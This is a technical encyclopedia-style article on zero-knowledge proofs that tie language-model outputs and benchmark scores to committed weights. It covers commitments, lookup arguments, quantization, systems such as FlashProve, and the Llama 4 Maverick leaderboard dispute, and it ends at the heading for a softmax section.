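# Zero-knowledge proofs of inference and benchmark results on committed model weights

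## What is being proved, and the cryptography behind it

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a block of data showing that a particular neural network produced a particular output, without revealing the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference means running a trained model on an input. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the developer to one set of weights, and each later proof connects an answer, or a whole benchmark score, to that value. Most of these proofs are zkSNARKs (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge), which are short and which anyone can check without interacting with the developer.

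Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, create the demand for these proofs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that outsiders must take such a model's benchmark results at face value, so a dishonest developer can make up the outputs or the average. An auditor can sometimes rerun the benchmark through the model's API, the interface through which customers send prompts, but this is expensive, and many consequential models, such as résumé screeners, have no public interface. Even a successful rerun doesn't show that customers will get the same model next month.

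### A disputed leaderboard entry

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025 with weights anyone could download. On LMArena, where users vote on the replies of competing chatbots, an entry named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed that this entry was the public release, then noticed that the released model did not give the expressive, emoji-filled replies of the leaderboard version.

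The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with* (2025) reported that LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, with prompts, replies and votes. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the organisers wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. They also promised to list the downloadable version and changed their rules. Meta had a partial defence, since LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted, and the label "Experimental" was correct. But nothing on the leaderboard showed that the result was not for the model readers could download.

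The leaderboard did not link each score to a specific set of weights. If LMArena had required a commitment with each entry and a proof with each reply, Meta could not have used the same commitment for its entry and the downloadable model, assuming that the customisation changed the weights. The proofs would not have shown whether votes for emoji-filled replies measure anything useful.

Customers of a closed model's API are worse off than LMArena's users were, because they have no downloadable model to compare. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, lists what a provider might secretly run instead of the advertised model: a smaller model when demand is high, the same model with less precise numbers or skipped layers, a truncated context, a cheaper hidden prompt, a smaller reasoning budget, or a cached answer to a similar question. Each substitution saves money,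 and if the provider makes it rarely enough, a customer cannot detect it from the text alone. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies hosting other developers' models have the same incentive. An outside evaluator knows which model it tested but cannot confirm that customers are getting it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

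Song reviews other remedies that take less computing time. Statistical comparison of replies needs reference samples from the true model and fails when the provider substitutes a fifth of the replies or fewer. Fingerprints of a model's internal values work well, but the checker needs the weights, the full context and the random seed, and a customer of a closed model has none of these. Secure hardware can attest to the code it ran, but the customer must then trust the chip's manufacturer. A signed receipt comes from the provider, which is the party under suspicion. A cryptographic proof avoids all of these difficulties but takes much more computing time.

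### The claim in symbols

Write *A* for the architecture (the sequence of operations and the sizes of the layers), *W* for the weights, *x* for the input, *y* for the output and *C* for the published commitment. The claim behind a proof of inference is then:

> The prover knows weights *W* such that Com(*W*) = *C* and *A*(*x*; *W*) = *y*.

Com is the public procedure that turns weights into a commitment. It also takes secret random numbers, which the notation here omits. The verifier receives *A*, *x*, *y*, *C* and a proof, usually written π, and accepts or rejects the proof. The prover never shares *W*.

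A real system has to sort many more items into public and secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which applies the same kind of proof to claims about training, gives an unusually complete list, and with small changes it serves for inference too:

| | The verifier sees | Only the prover sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model | architecture, scale factors for rounding to integers, lookup tables, commitment | weights, and the random numbers that hide them in the commitment |
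| Computation | input, output | every intermediate value, including constants that depend on the data |

Systems differ in what they hide. In Kang and colleagues' *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), the prover can hide the weights, the input or both, and publishes a commitment to whatever it hides. Hiding the input this way protects it only from the verifier. *NanoZK* (2026) states that the provider still reads the user's prompt in the clear, as with an ordinary API. The architecture is harder to keep secret, because checking a proof normally requires knowing which operations it covers. FlashProve, the prototype that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2026, hides the weights but not the architecture, as Infobae reported in *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Song's design, which is not Anthropic's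 despite its name, aims to hide the depth and width as well, but so far it fixes the model's coarse geometry in a public profile.

Both equations in the claim are needed. Without Com(*W*) = *C*, the claim would be nearly worthless, because for almost any architecture it is easy to find weights that give a chosen output, for example by setting the last layer to always produce *y*. The prover must also claim to know *W*, not just that *W* exists. A commitment may be 32 bytes long while the weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, so an enormous number of different weight settings must share each possible commitment. Very probably, at least one of them produces whatever *y* a cheating prover wants, so a claim that such weights exist is empty. A claim to know them is meaningful because nobody can find weights that match the commitment and produce that chosen *y*.

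Proving a benchmark score means proving the same claim for every question, plus the arithmetic that turns the answers into a score. South and colleagues attach a hash of the weights, H(*W*), to the score and require the same H(*W*) in any later proof about a customer's reply. The shared hash links the score to the model that answers the customer.

As worded, the claim covers only the relation between *x*, *y* and *W*, not when or on which machine the provider calculated *y*. South and colleagues use this in a strategy called "predict, then prove", in which the user gets the reply at once and the proof seconds or minutes later. The claim also requires *A* to be a precisely specified calculation. In most systems *A* is an integer version of the network, which can differ slightly from the version served to users. To cover the served version, Song replaces the exact equation with a tolerance.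 The verifier accepts if the share of the computation outside rounding error and the share of tokens (the units of text a model generates) that break the sampling rule both stay below public thresholds. Each threshold is one half by default, so the claim about any individual token is much weaker than under the exact equation.

### The properties of a proof, on a model with two weights

A model small enough to calculate by hand can illustrate the definitions. Its architecture is *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its secret weights are (3, 5). On the input (2, 4), it outputs 3·2 + 5·4 = 26.

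The *prover* is the party that makes the proof, here the developer who holds (3, 5). The *verifier* is the party that checks it, perhaps a customer who has seen only the commitment, the input and the 26. The *statement* is the public claim: "I know weights that open this commitment and give 26 on (2, 4)." The *witness* is the secret data that make the statement true, in this case the weights and the intermediate products 6 and 20. (South and colleagues use "witness" more loosely, for the data fed into the proof, public items included.)

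*Completeness* means that the verifier accepts an honest proof of a true statement. If the developer runs the two-weight model correctly and proves 26, the check passes. Completeness becomes a real constraint when the computation involves rounding. Song sets a target of at most one failure in 2²⁰ replies (about a million) for an honest provider.

*Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, so a developer who falsely claims 27 should fail. *NanoZK* reports a soundness error of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. A zkSNARK is sound only against provers with limited computing power, so cryptographers call it an "argument" rather than a proof in the strict sense.

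*Knowledge of the witness*, or knowledge soundness, is the stronger property that the claim above requires. It means that anyone who can produce an accepted proof must possess suitable weights. Cryptographers define "possess" using an extractor, a procedure that could recover the witness from the prover's program if given control of it. A developer who had copied the commitment from a rival's website but did not have the weights (3, 5) could not produce an accepted proof.

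*Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. To show that a proof has this property, cryptographers describe a simulator, a procedure that produces convincing imitations of the proof without having the weights. Anything the verifier could learn from a real proof, it could also learn from an imitation, so the real proof reveals nothing more about the weights. The model's output can still reveal information about them, and the proof does not prevent this. A customer who receives the output 26 for the input (2, 4) learns that 2*w*₁ + 4*w*₂ = 26, and a second query on (1, 0) would return 3 and expose both weights.

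A verifier that does not need the weights may still learn something about them. *Sable* (2026) is a system for exact proofs of language-model inference. Its main proof can be checked without the weights, but it is not zero-knowledge because it reveals certain combinations of the computation's internal values. In the small model, a verifier who learned that *w*₁ + 7*w*₂ = 38 could combine this with the public 26 to find that *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = 5.

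*Succinctness* means that the proof grows much more slowly than the computation. This has no benefit when there are only two weights, but it matters for large models. FlashProve's proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, while the model's weights take up roughly 200 gigabytes at four bits each.

The calculations all take place in a *finite field*, which is the integers modulo a prime or an extension of them. Modulo 17, for example, 26 becomes 9. Division works without fractions, so 1/3 is 6, because 3 · 6 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. But 9 and 26 can no longer be told apart, so real systems must make sure that no value wraps around unnoticed. Kang and colleagues use a prime of 254 bits.

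Fields are useful here because two different polynomials of degree *d* over a field agree on at most *d* points. A proof system recasts "every step of the computation was correct" as a claim that certain polynomials are equal, so the verifier can test the claim at a random point instead of repeating the computation. For example, 3*t* + 5 and 4*t* + 1 modulo 17 agree only at *t* = 4, where both are 0, so a random *t* exposes the difference 16 times out of 17. With a 254-bit prime and polynomials of degree one million, the chance of missing a difference falls to about 2⁻²³⁴.

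Randomness also allows a proof to guarantee that the prover knows *w*₁ while revealing nothing about it. The prover first commits to a random number *m*, then receives a challenge *c* and answers with *m* + *c* · *w*₁, which the verifier checks against the two commitments. Modulo 17, with *m* = 10 and *w*₁ = 3, the answer to the challenge 2 is 16. Since *m* could have been any number, this answer alone reveals nothing about *w*₁. An extractor, however, can rewind the prover to just after it chose *m* and send the challenge 5 instead, which gives the answer 8. The two answers differ by 9 modulo 17 and the challenges differ by 3, so the extractor divides 9 by 3 and recovers the secret weight, 3. A real verifier cannot do this because it gets only one run. *zkLLMPoT* uses random masks like *m*, so that each message is uniformly random among those that would pass the next check.

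All of this works only if the prover doesn't know the challenge in advance. A cheating prover who knew that the test point would be *t* = 4 could pass off 4*t* + 1 as 3*t* + 5. In an interactive protocol, the verifier sends the challenge only after the prover has committed. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* removes the need for interaction by having the prover calculate each challenge as a hash (a scrambled digest) of the statement and every message so far. If the prover swaps in another polynomial, the hash changes and so does the test point. A customer, court or regulator can check the resulting file years later without the prover's help.

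However, a cheating prover can now retry in private until the hash produces a favorable challenge. In the field of 17 elements, this takes about 17 attempts. Lim and Yong's *Seal, then Sample* (2026) describes a system that proves only a few randomly chosen blocks of a network. Song reports that such a search against this system takes 12.5 milliseconds on the prover's own machine, so the system needs challenges from an outside source. Song's own design allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the lifetime of the service and keeps the chance that any of them succeeds below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

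### A short history

In 2020 researchers proved the accuracy of committed decision trees, models that classify by a sequence of yes-or-no tests. Proofs for neural networks followed within a year. zkCNN (2021) used protocols tailored to convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the time, while Mystique (2021) relied on interactive proofs. Work of that period used small test datasets such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In 2022 Kang and colleagues moved to full-resolution photographs from ImageNet. They used Halo2, a general-purpose proof system, whereas many earlier researchers had designed protocols only for neural networks. Their proved version of MobileNet v2 had the right label among its top five guesses for 79% of images. In 2024 South and colleagues moved from proving single outputs to proving scores. Their evaluation attestations package proofs over a dataset, and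 they demonstrated them on classifiers, recurrent networks and a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

Language models have dominated the work since then. By Song's account, ZKML (2024) proved inference for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters, and zkLLM, in the same year, did so for Llama 2 with 13 billion. *zkGPT* (2025), by Qu, Sun and colleagues, presented a much faster proof for GPT-2. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proofs as historically many orders of magnitude slower than inference, with the gap closing over the past two years. Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, the release that had caused the dispute on LMArena. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights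 for each token, in this case about 16 billion of 400 billion. The team also proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Anthropic calls the system a research prototype. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and proves an integer version of the model with deterministic decoding, so a reply that the served version generated with random sampling may differ from the one the proof covers.

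## Committing to the weights

A commitment needs two properties. *Binding* means that the developer cannot find a second set of weights that fits the same published value *C*. *Hiding* means that *C* reveals nothing about the weights. A plain hash of the weight file, using a function such as SHA-256, is binding because nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash, but it is not hiding. The two-weight model has only 17 · 17 = 289 possible pairs of weights modulo 17, so a customer could hash all of them and look for a match. A real model has far too many possible weights for this, but a customer who suspects that a "proprietary" model is a renamed open one could hash the public file and compare. To prevent both attacks, the developer adds a long, secret random number, called a salt, to the weights before hashing.

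A salted hash would be enough if the developer planned to hand the weights to an auditor one day. But a proof of inference has to show that the secret weights used in the calculation are the ones committed to in *C*, and the direct way is to recompute the hash inside the proof. This takes a lot of computation because SHA-256 operates on individual bits, while a proof system adds and multiplies in a finite field. Each call to SHA-256 becomes about 25,000 constraints (equations that the proof must satisfy), according to *NanoZK*, and handles 64 bytes. The small version of GPT-2 has 124 million weights, which at two bytes each would need about 3.9 million calls and 97 billion constraints. *NanoZK* puts the model's entire forward pass at more than one billion constraints, so proving the hash could take many times more work than proving the inference.

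### A Merkle tree over blocks of weights

A Merkle tree lets the developer open one part of the file without the rest. Suppose the developer cuts the weights into four blocks:

1. It hashes each block with its own salt, which gives *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄.
2. It hashes these in pairs, which gives *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄.
3. It hashes *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ together and publishes the result, the root, as *C*.

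To show that block 3 belongs to the committed file, the developer supplies the block, its salt, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The verifier hashes the block, combines the result with *h*₄ and then with *h*₁₂, and checks that this gives *C*. With a million blocks, the verifier needs only 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes. If the block must stay secret, the prover includes the block and its hashes in the witness and does the same check inside the proof. In *NanoZK*, *C* is a Merkle root over all the weights in a fixed order, and each layer's proof includes a check that that layer's weights belong under the root.

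The tree suits a mixture-of-experts model, where each token needs only a few blocks. A dense model uses every weight for every token, so the prover would have to open every block, which would take at least as much hashing as a plain hash.

### A polynomial through the weights

A polynomial commitment avoids this by letting the verifier test all the weights at once. The developer treats the weights as values of a polynomial and commits to that polynomial. For the weights (3, 5), the polynomial with *w*(0) = 3 and *w*(1) = 5 is *w*(*t*) = 3 + 2*t*. Later the verifier picks a random point, say *t* = 4, and the prover answers 11 with a short proof that the committed polynomial has this value there. A prover who had switched to the weights (3, 6) would have the polynomial 3 + 3*t*, which gives 15 at *t* = 4. The two polynomials agree only at *t* = 0, so a random point almost always exposes the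 switch.

A proof of a matrix multiplication can end in a claim about a single value of the weight polynomial, so opening one value can be enough to check a whole layer. But each opened value, like each output of the model, reveals an equation that the weights satisfy, so a zero-knowledge system must mask the values it opens.

### Elliptic curves or hashes

Developers can build a polynomial commitment in two main ways. The older one uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but no ordinary computer can feasibly recover the number from the result. With public points *G*₁, *G*₂ and *H*, the developer can commit to the weights (3, 5) by publishing *C* = 3*G*₁ + 5*G*₂ + *rH*, where *r* is a secret random number. These commitments are *homomorphic*, meaning that adding two of them gives a commitment to the sums of their weights.

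The two common elliptic-curve schemes are KZG, named after its inventors Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, and IPA, the inner product argument. KZG needs a trusted setup, in which someone derives the public points from a secret number and must then destroy that number, because anyone who kept it could open commitments to false values. IPA has no such secret, but its proofs take longer to check. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) tested both on a reduced GPT-2 with 81 million weights. Verification took 14 milliseconds with KZG and 6.6 seconds with IPA.

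A large quantum computer could recover the secret numbers that elliptic curves protect. This would break binding, because a developer could then find other weights that produce an old *C*. Hiding would still hold for the formula above, because every possible pair of weights has some *r* that produces the same *C*.

The other approach needs only a hash function and a Reed–Solomon code, which stretches the data by calculating the polynomial at extra points. Over *t* = 0 to 7, the weights (3, 5) become 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 0. The weights (3, 6) become 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 1, 4, 7, which differs in seven of the eight positions. The developer publishes the Merkle root of the stretched list, and the prover later opens some randomly chosen positions. Because changing one weight alters most of the list, checking a modest number of positions is enough to catch the change. Quantum computers have no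 comparably powerful attack on hash functions. FlashProve belongs to this family, and Anthropic says it offers security against quantum computers (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

| | KZG | IPA | Reed–Solomon with hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted setup | yes | no | no |
| Security depends on | elliptic curves | elliptic curves | hash functions |
| Binding against a large quantum computer | no | no | yes, as far as anyone knows |
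| Reported size of a proof | 15 kB (GPT-2, 81 million weights) | 19 kB (same model) | about 19 MB (Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights) |

The sizes can't be compared fairly because the models differ by a factor of about 5,000. But hash-based proofs do tend to be larger, since they have to include Merkle hashes for the positions they open.

### Linking the commitment to the inference proof

The prover still has to show that the weights used in the calculation match the commitment *C*. According to Lycklama and colleagues, most research on proofs of machine learning ignored this step, and the few teams that handled it usually recomputed the commitment inside the proof. Lycklama and colleagues measured the overhead of that approach using Poseidon, a hash function designed for finite fields, where it takes much less computation than SHA-256. With KZG, the check multiplied the prover's time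 by 3.3 to 17.1, depending on the model. For VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million weights, the factor was 11.5, so the prover spent more than nine tenths of its time on the check. For GPT-2, the method ran out of memory on a machine with 4,096 gigabytes.

The work of hashing the weights depends on how many there are, even if the network does little with each one. As researchers reduce the work of proving the network's calculation, the commitment check therefore takes up a growing share of the total.

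Commit-and-prove designs start from the fact that a proof system usually commits to its witness anyway. The prover then only has to show that this internal commitment and the published one contain the same weights. An earlier design of this kind, Lunar, needed 20 alignment proofs and 20 linking proofs for the image classifier MobileNet, because the weights lay scattered across the internal layout. Artemis replaces these with a comparison at one random point. It uses the weights as the polynomial's coefficients, so the model (3, 5) becomes *w*(*t*) = 3 + 5*t*. Modulo 17, the comparison works like this:

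1. The prover commits to the weights it used in the calculation and to a random mask, *μ* = 10.
2. It receives two random challenges, *α* = 2 and *β* = 4.
3. Inside the proof, it calculates *μ* + *α* · *w*(*β*) from the weights it used. This gives 10 + 2 · 23 = 56, which is 5 modulo 17.
4. Outside the proof, the verifier multiplies the published commitment by *α* and adds the commitment to the mask, which the homomorphic property allows. The prover opens the result at *β*, and the verifier checks that the answer is also 5.

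A prover who had calculated with (3, 6) would get 13 in step 3. The mask keeps the opened number from revealing anything about the weights. Like any challenge, *β* must come after the commitment, because a prover who knew it in advance could correct for the gap between the true and false weights at that point. The challenge *α* stops the prover from cancelling the gap by using one mask inside the proof and a different one outside.

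Step 3 takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, far fewer operations than hashing needs. With KZG, Lycklama and colleagues found that Artemis and their simpler variant, Apollo, added 1% to 15% to the prover's time. With IPA, which only Artemis supports, the increase was 3% to 45%. On GPT-2, memory use with KZG rose from 609 to 679 gigabytes. These are strong results, though the largest model tested had 81 million weights. The published commitment also has to be homomorphic. Merkle roots are not, so a hash-based system like FlashProve needs another way to link the commitment to the proof.

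### How long a commitment lasts

In FlashProve, one commitment to a model covers many requests. For Llama 4 Maverick, making the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and each client downloads 6.5 megabytes of commitment data, Help Net Security reports. The commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the developer has to make a new one. At about 110 tokens a second, one GPU would need almost five years to prove that many full-length requests, but a thousand GPUs would need less than two days. Even then, making the commitment would take little time compared with the proving.

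Song describes a general reason to limit the number of requests against a hash-based commitment, even though the committed value never changes. Each proof publicly opens a few positions of the same stretched list, and every opened position gives an equation about the weights. The developer can protect the weights by adding random terms to the polynomial, for example 3 + 2*t* + 10*t*(*t* − 1). This polynomial still equals 3 at *t* = 0 and 5 at *t* = 1, so the prover must never open those two positions. One opened value elsewhere, such as 12 at *t* = 4, reveals nothing about the weights, because any pair of weights is consistent with it for some random term. Three opened values determine the entire polynomial, and therefore the weights.

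A larger supply of random terms protects more proofs, but any fixed supply eventually runs out. Using new masks for each proof does not help, because the verifier has to read the original list. Running out of random terms is probably why FlashProve has a limit, though other design choices may also have affected the exact figure of 16 million.

An elliptic-curve scheme can avoid the problem, because the prover can add a new mask to the commitment itself, as in Artemis. But Lycklama and colleagues found that VerITAS, a system for proving how someone edited an image, still reveals values of the committed polynomial with each proof. Adding a fixed number of random terms would not fix the leak, because nobody knows in advance how many proofs will use the same commitment.

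Song claims to have a hash-based commitment that can be used for any number of proofs, but the FlashProve-Next preprint is unreviewed, so the claim needs outside checking. The provider arranges the weights in rows, stretches each row to four times its length and builds a salted Merkle tree over the columns. Each proof selects random columns. Their positions are public, but their contents and Merkle hashes are part of the witness. The prover checks them inside the zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier learns only that the check succeeded. This requires hashing inside the proof, but only for 123 columns instead of the whole model. By Song's calculation, weights that don't match the commitment pass with a probability of at most 0.55¹²³, or about 2⁻¹⁰⁶.

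The design requires a lot of setup computation and storage. The provider must publish a one-time proof that it encoded the weights correctly. Generating this proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million weights, took Song an hour on a consumer graphics card. The encoding takes up 32 bytes per weight, or 64 with the data Song uses to allow for rounding errors. At Maverick's size, that would be roughly 13 or 26 terabytes, compared with 200 gigabytes for the weights themselves. Song also lists the zero-knowledge argument for the newest and fastest version of the prover as unfinished.

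### What must accompany the commitment

Different model architectures can use the same weights. With the weights (3, 5) and the input (2, 4), the two-weight model outputs 26, but an architecture that read the inputs in reverse order would output 22. The developer must therefore publish the architecture with *C* or, if the system hides the architecture, commit to it too. The tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model reads, also matters because a different tokenizer would feed different numbers to the same weights.

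The identifier also needs to specify the number format, because "Llama 4 Maverick" alone could refer to two versions that often produce different text. Anthropic's team compared FlashProve's integer version of Maverick, which has 4-bit weights, with 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference. None of the replies matched the integer model's top choice at every token, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*.

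Song's identifier covers more than most: the exact bits of the deployed weights and the rules for reading them, the tokenizer, the hidden prompts, and the rule and secret key for random sampling. The provider commits to the secret items without publishing them. Prompts and keys have a separate small commitment, so the provider can change a prompt without encoding all the weights again. The identifier still changes, so customers can see that something is different.

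*C* does not show when the developer made it. A developer could commit after seeing a benchmark's questions and then backdate the commitment, so someone else has to record the date. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, includes a suitable rule in a sample agreement between governments. Developers would lodge commitments to all checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), and to the software around the models, with at least one independent body. Such a system would depend on developers continuing to publish a fingerprint of every model they release. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*.

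Models also change after release, so customers need a public register that lists each new commitment, its date, the commitment it replaces and the reason. A test score for the old commitment should not carry over to the new one unless the developer proves that both contain the same weights, for instance by opening them at the same random point under a mask. Without such a proof, a customer could not tell a routine renewal after 16 million requests from a change of model.

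## Turning a neural network into arithmetic that can be proved

Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a few significant digits and an exponent, and rounds after almost every operation. Because of this rounding, a sum can depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result is rounded back down, but adding 0.4 + 0.4 first and then 100 gives 101. In a finite field nothing is rounded, so a sum is the same in any order. However, a field has no number between 3 and 4, and no natural way to decide which of two elements is larger. Modulo 17, for example, 16 and −1 are the same element, so it could be considered either larger or smaller than 2.

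A prover could emulate floating point in a finite field by representing each rounding step bit by bit. Qu and colleagues note that an earlier system built this way needs thousands of constraints to prove division and exponentiation. Most developers of proof systems therefore convert the network into an integer version and prove the integer computation. Some cryptographers, including Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (2025), are working on proofs that tolerate rounding.

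### Fixed-point numbers

Fixed-point quantization multiplies every number by a fixed scale and rounds the result to the nearest integer. At a scale of 256, 0.73 becomes 187 (from 186.88) and 1.41 becomes 361 (from 360.96). Their product, 187 × 361 = 67,507, has a scale of 256 × 256 = 65,536. To return to the original scale, the prover divides by 256 and rounds, which gives 264. This represents 264/256, or about 1.031, while the true product is about 1.029.

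This last division, called rescaling, keeps the numbers from outgrowing the field. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses a scale of 2¹⁶. Without rescaling, multiplying sixteen numbers at that scale would produce a scale of 2²⁵⁶, which is too large for a 254-bit prime. In a matrix product, the prover can add up all the products for one entry before rescaling once, because addition in the field is exact.

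Qu and colleagues use 16-bit integers and give each layer or tensor (block of numbers) its own scale, so that small values do not lose most of their digits. The scales of two factors and their product then rarely cancel to a round number, so the prover rescales the product by an approximate ratio, written as a fraction of two 16-bit integers.

### Why the prover must prove the rounding

Division in the field can't replace rescaling. Because 67,507 is not a multiple of 256, field division returns an enormous element that wraps around to 67,507 when multiplied by 256, and it has nothing to do with 264. The prover instead divides outside the proof and adds the quotient and the remainder to the witness:

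> 67,507 = 256 · 264 − 77

This equation is easy to check, but it doesn't by itself prove that the quotient is correct. A cheating prover could claim a quotient of 300, which stands for 1.17, and the equation would still hold with a remainder of −9,293. With this freedom at every rounding step, a prover could use the committed weights and still make the network produce almost any output.

The proof therefore needs a *range check*, which shows that the remainder lies between −128 and 127. In ordinary integer arithmetic, only the quotient 264 leaves such a remainder. In a finite field, however, numbers wrap around, so the quotient needs a range check too. For example, in the field of 17 elements, with remainders allowed from −2 to 1, the correct result of dividing 7 by 4 is 2 with remainder −1. A cheating prover could instead claim 6 with remainder 0, because 4 · 6 = 24, which equals 7 modulo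 17. Limiting the quotient to 0, 1, 2 or 3 rules this out. Sun and colleagues range-check both the quotient and the remainder.

Qu and colleagues write the rounding as a pair of inequalities. The quotient 264 is correct if twice the product, 135,014, is at least 256 · (2 · 264 − 1) = 134,912 and less than 256 · (2 · 264 + 1) = 135,424. This form also works when the divisor is secret instead of constant, which softmax and normalization require.

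Older range checks split the number into bits. To show that a remainder lies between −128 and 127, the prover adds 128, writes the result as eight bits, and proves for each bit *b* that *b* · (*b* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1. This takes nine equations, one for each bit and one to show that the bits together represent the number. Newer systems look the number up in a table instead.

Even with tables, rounding takes up much of the prover's time. When Qu and colleagues proved GPT-2, lookups took 12.1 of the 21.8 seconds, and most of the lookups were range checks. The lookups took 22.4 seconds before they merged neighbouring rounding steps to reduce the number of checks. Their formulas give 43,584 roundings for a GPT-2 attention layer with 32 tokens before merging and 30,912 after. Merging doesn't make the result less accurate, because rounding once always lands at least as close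 to the exact value as rounding twice. For example, 2.46 rounds to 2, but rounding it first to 2.5 and then to a whole number gives 3.

### The operations in a transformer block

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers (768 in the small GPT-2) and passes these lists through a stack of similar blocks. In each block, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately.

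| Step | What it calculates | Additions and multiplications only? |
|---|---|---|
| Projections | multiplies each token's list by weight matrices, giving queries, keys and values | yes |
| Attention scores | multiplies queries by keys and divides by a constant | yes |
| Softmax | turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 | no: exponentials and a division |
| Weighted sum, output projection | multiplies the values by these weights, then by another weight matrix | yes |
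| Residual connection | adds the input of the attention or feed-forward part back to its output | yes |
| Normalization | adjusts each token's list to a standard spread | no: a square root and a division |
| Feed-forward matrices | multiplies each token's list by large weight matrices | yes |
| Activation function | bends each number, for example by replacing negative values with 0 | no: a comparison or an exponential |

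The steps marked "yes" still involve rescaling. The prover can fold the constant in the attention scores into the rescaling that follows the multiplication, so it doesn't need a separate step. Both inputs to a residual connection must be at the same scale.

Matrix products make up most of the computation in ordinary inference, and provers handle them efficiently with the sumcheck protocol. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) assigns sumcheck to matrix products and residual connections, and lookup tables to softmax, normalization and the smoother activation functions. For ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative values with 0, it lists splitting the value into bits, since one bit gives the sign.

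### Lookup arguments

A lookup argument proves that a list of secret values appears in a public table. If each row of the table holds an input and the matching output, the prover can use it to prove a function that would be awkward to express by addition and multiplication. Here is a table for e⁻ˣ, with outputs at a scale of 8:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

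Suppose the network used this function on the inputs 1, 3 and 1 and got 3, 0 and 3. The prover has to show that all three pairs are in the table without revealing which rows they came from. The method of Sun and colleagues, tlookup, works as follows modulo 17:

1. The prover commits to its three secret pairs.
2. The verifier sends a random number, *α* = 2, which merges each pair (*x*, *y*) into the single value *x* + 2*y*. The rows of the table become 16, 7, 4 and 3, and the secret pairs become 7, 3 and 7.
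3. The prover counts how often it used each row, which gives 0, 2, 0 and 1, and commits to these counts.
4. The verifier sends another random number, *β* = 5. The prover adds up 1/(5 + *s*) over its secret values *s*, and count/(5 + *t*) over the table's values *t*, and proves that the two sums are equal.

The secret values give 1/12 + 1/8 + 1/12. Modulo 17, this is 10 + 15 + 10 = 35, which reduces to 1. The table gives 2/12 + 1/8, which is also 1. To prove that it calculated the fractions correctly, the prover supplies each fraction's value and shows that multiplying it by the denominator gives 1.

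The test works because each fraction's denominator becomes 0 at a particular value of *β*. A secret value that is missing from the table contributes a fraction whose denominator no row shares, so no set of counts can make the two sums agree for every *β*. If the prover had claimed that the function turns 1 into 4, the pair would merge into 9, and the fractions for the secret values would add up to 2 instead of 1. A prover that already knew *β* was 5 could match that sum with the counts 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it must commit to its counts before it learns *β*.

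In Sun and colleagues' analysis, the chance that a false value passes is roughly the number of lookups times the number of rows, divided by the size of the field. With a billion lookups, 65,536 rows and a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, the chance is about 2⁻²⁰⁸. The prover's work grows in proportion to the number of lookups. A graphics processor can calculate many of the fractions at once, whereas many earlier lookup arguments had to go through the values in sequence.

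Large tables are the main difficulty. A 16-bit input needs 65,536 rows, but a 32-bit input, such as the product of two 16-bit numbers before rescaling, needs 4.3 billion. For ReLU, Sun and colleagues avoid this by splitting each number into a quotient and a remainder. One table of 65,536 rows lists the quotients with their ReLU outputs, and another of the same size is used to range-check the remainder, for a total of 131,072 rows instead of 4.3 billion. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar method that cuts long inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits. Qu and colleagues use Lasso, a lookup argument that replaces a very large table with much smaller ones if the table has a regular structure. Their range-check table is a list of consecutive numbers, which has such a structure and can run past 2³².

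### Softmax

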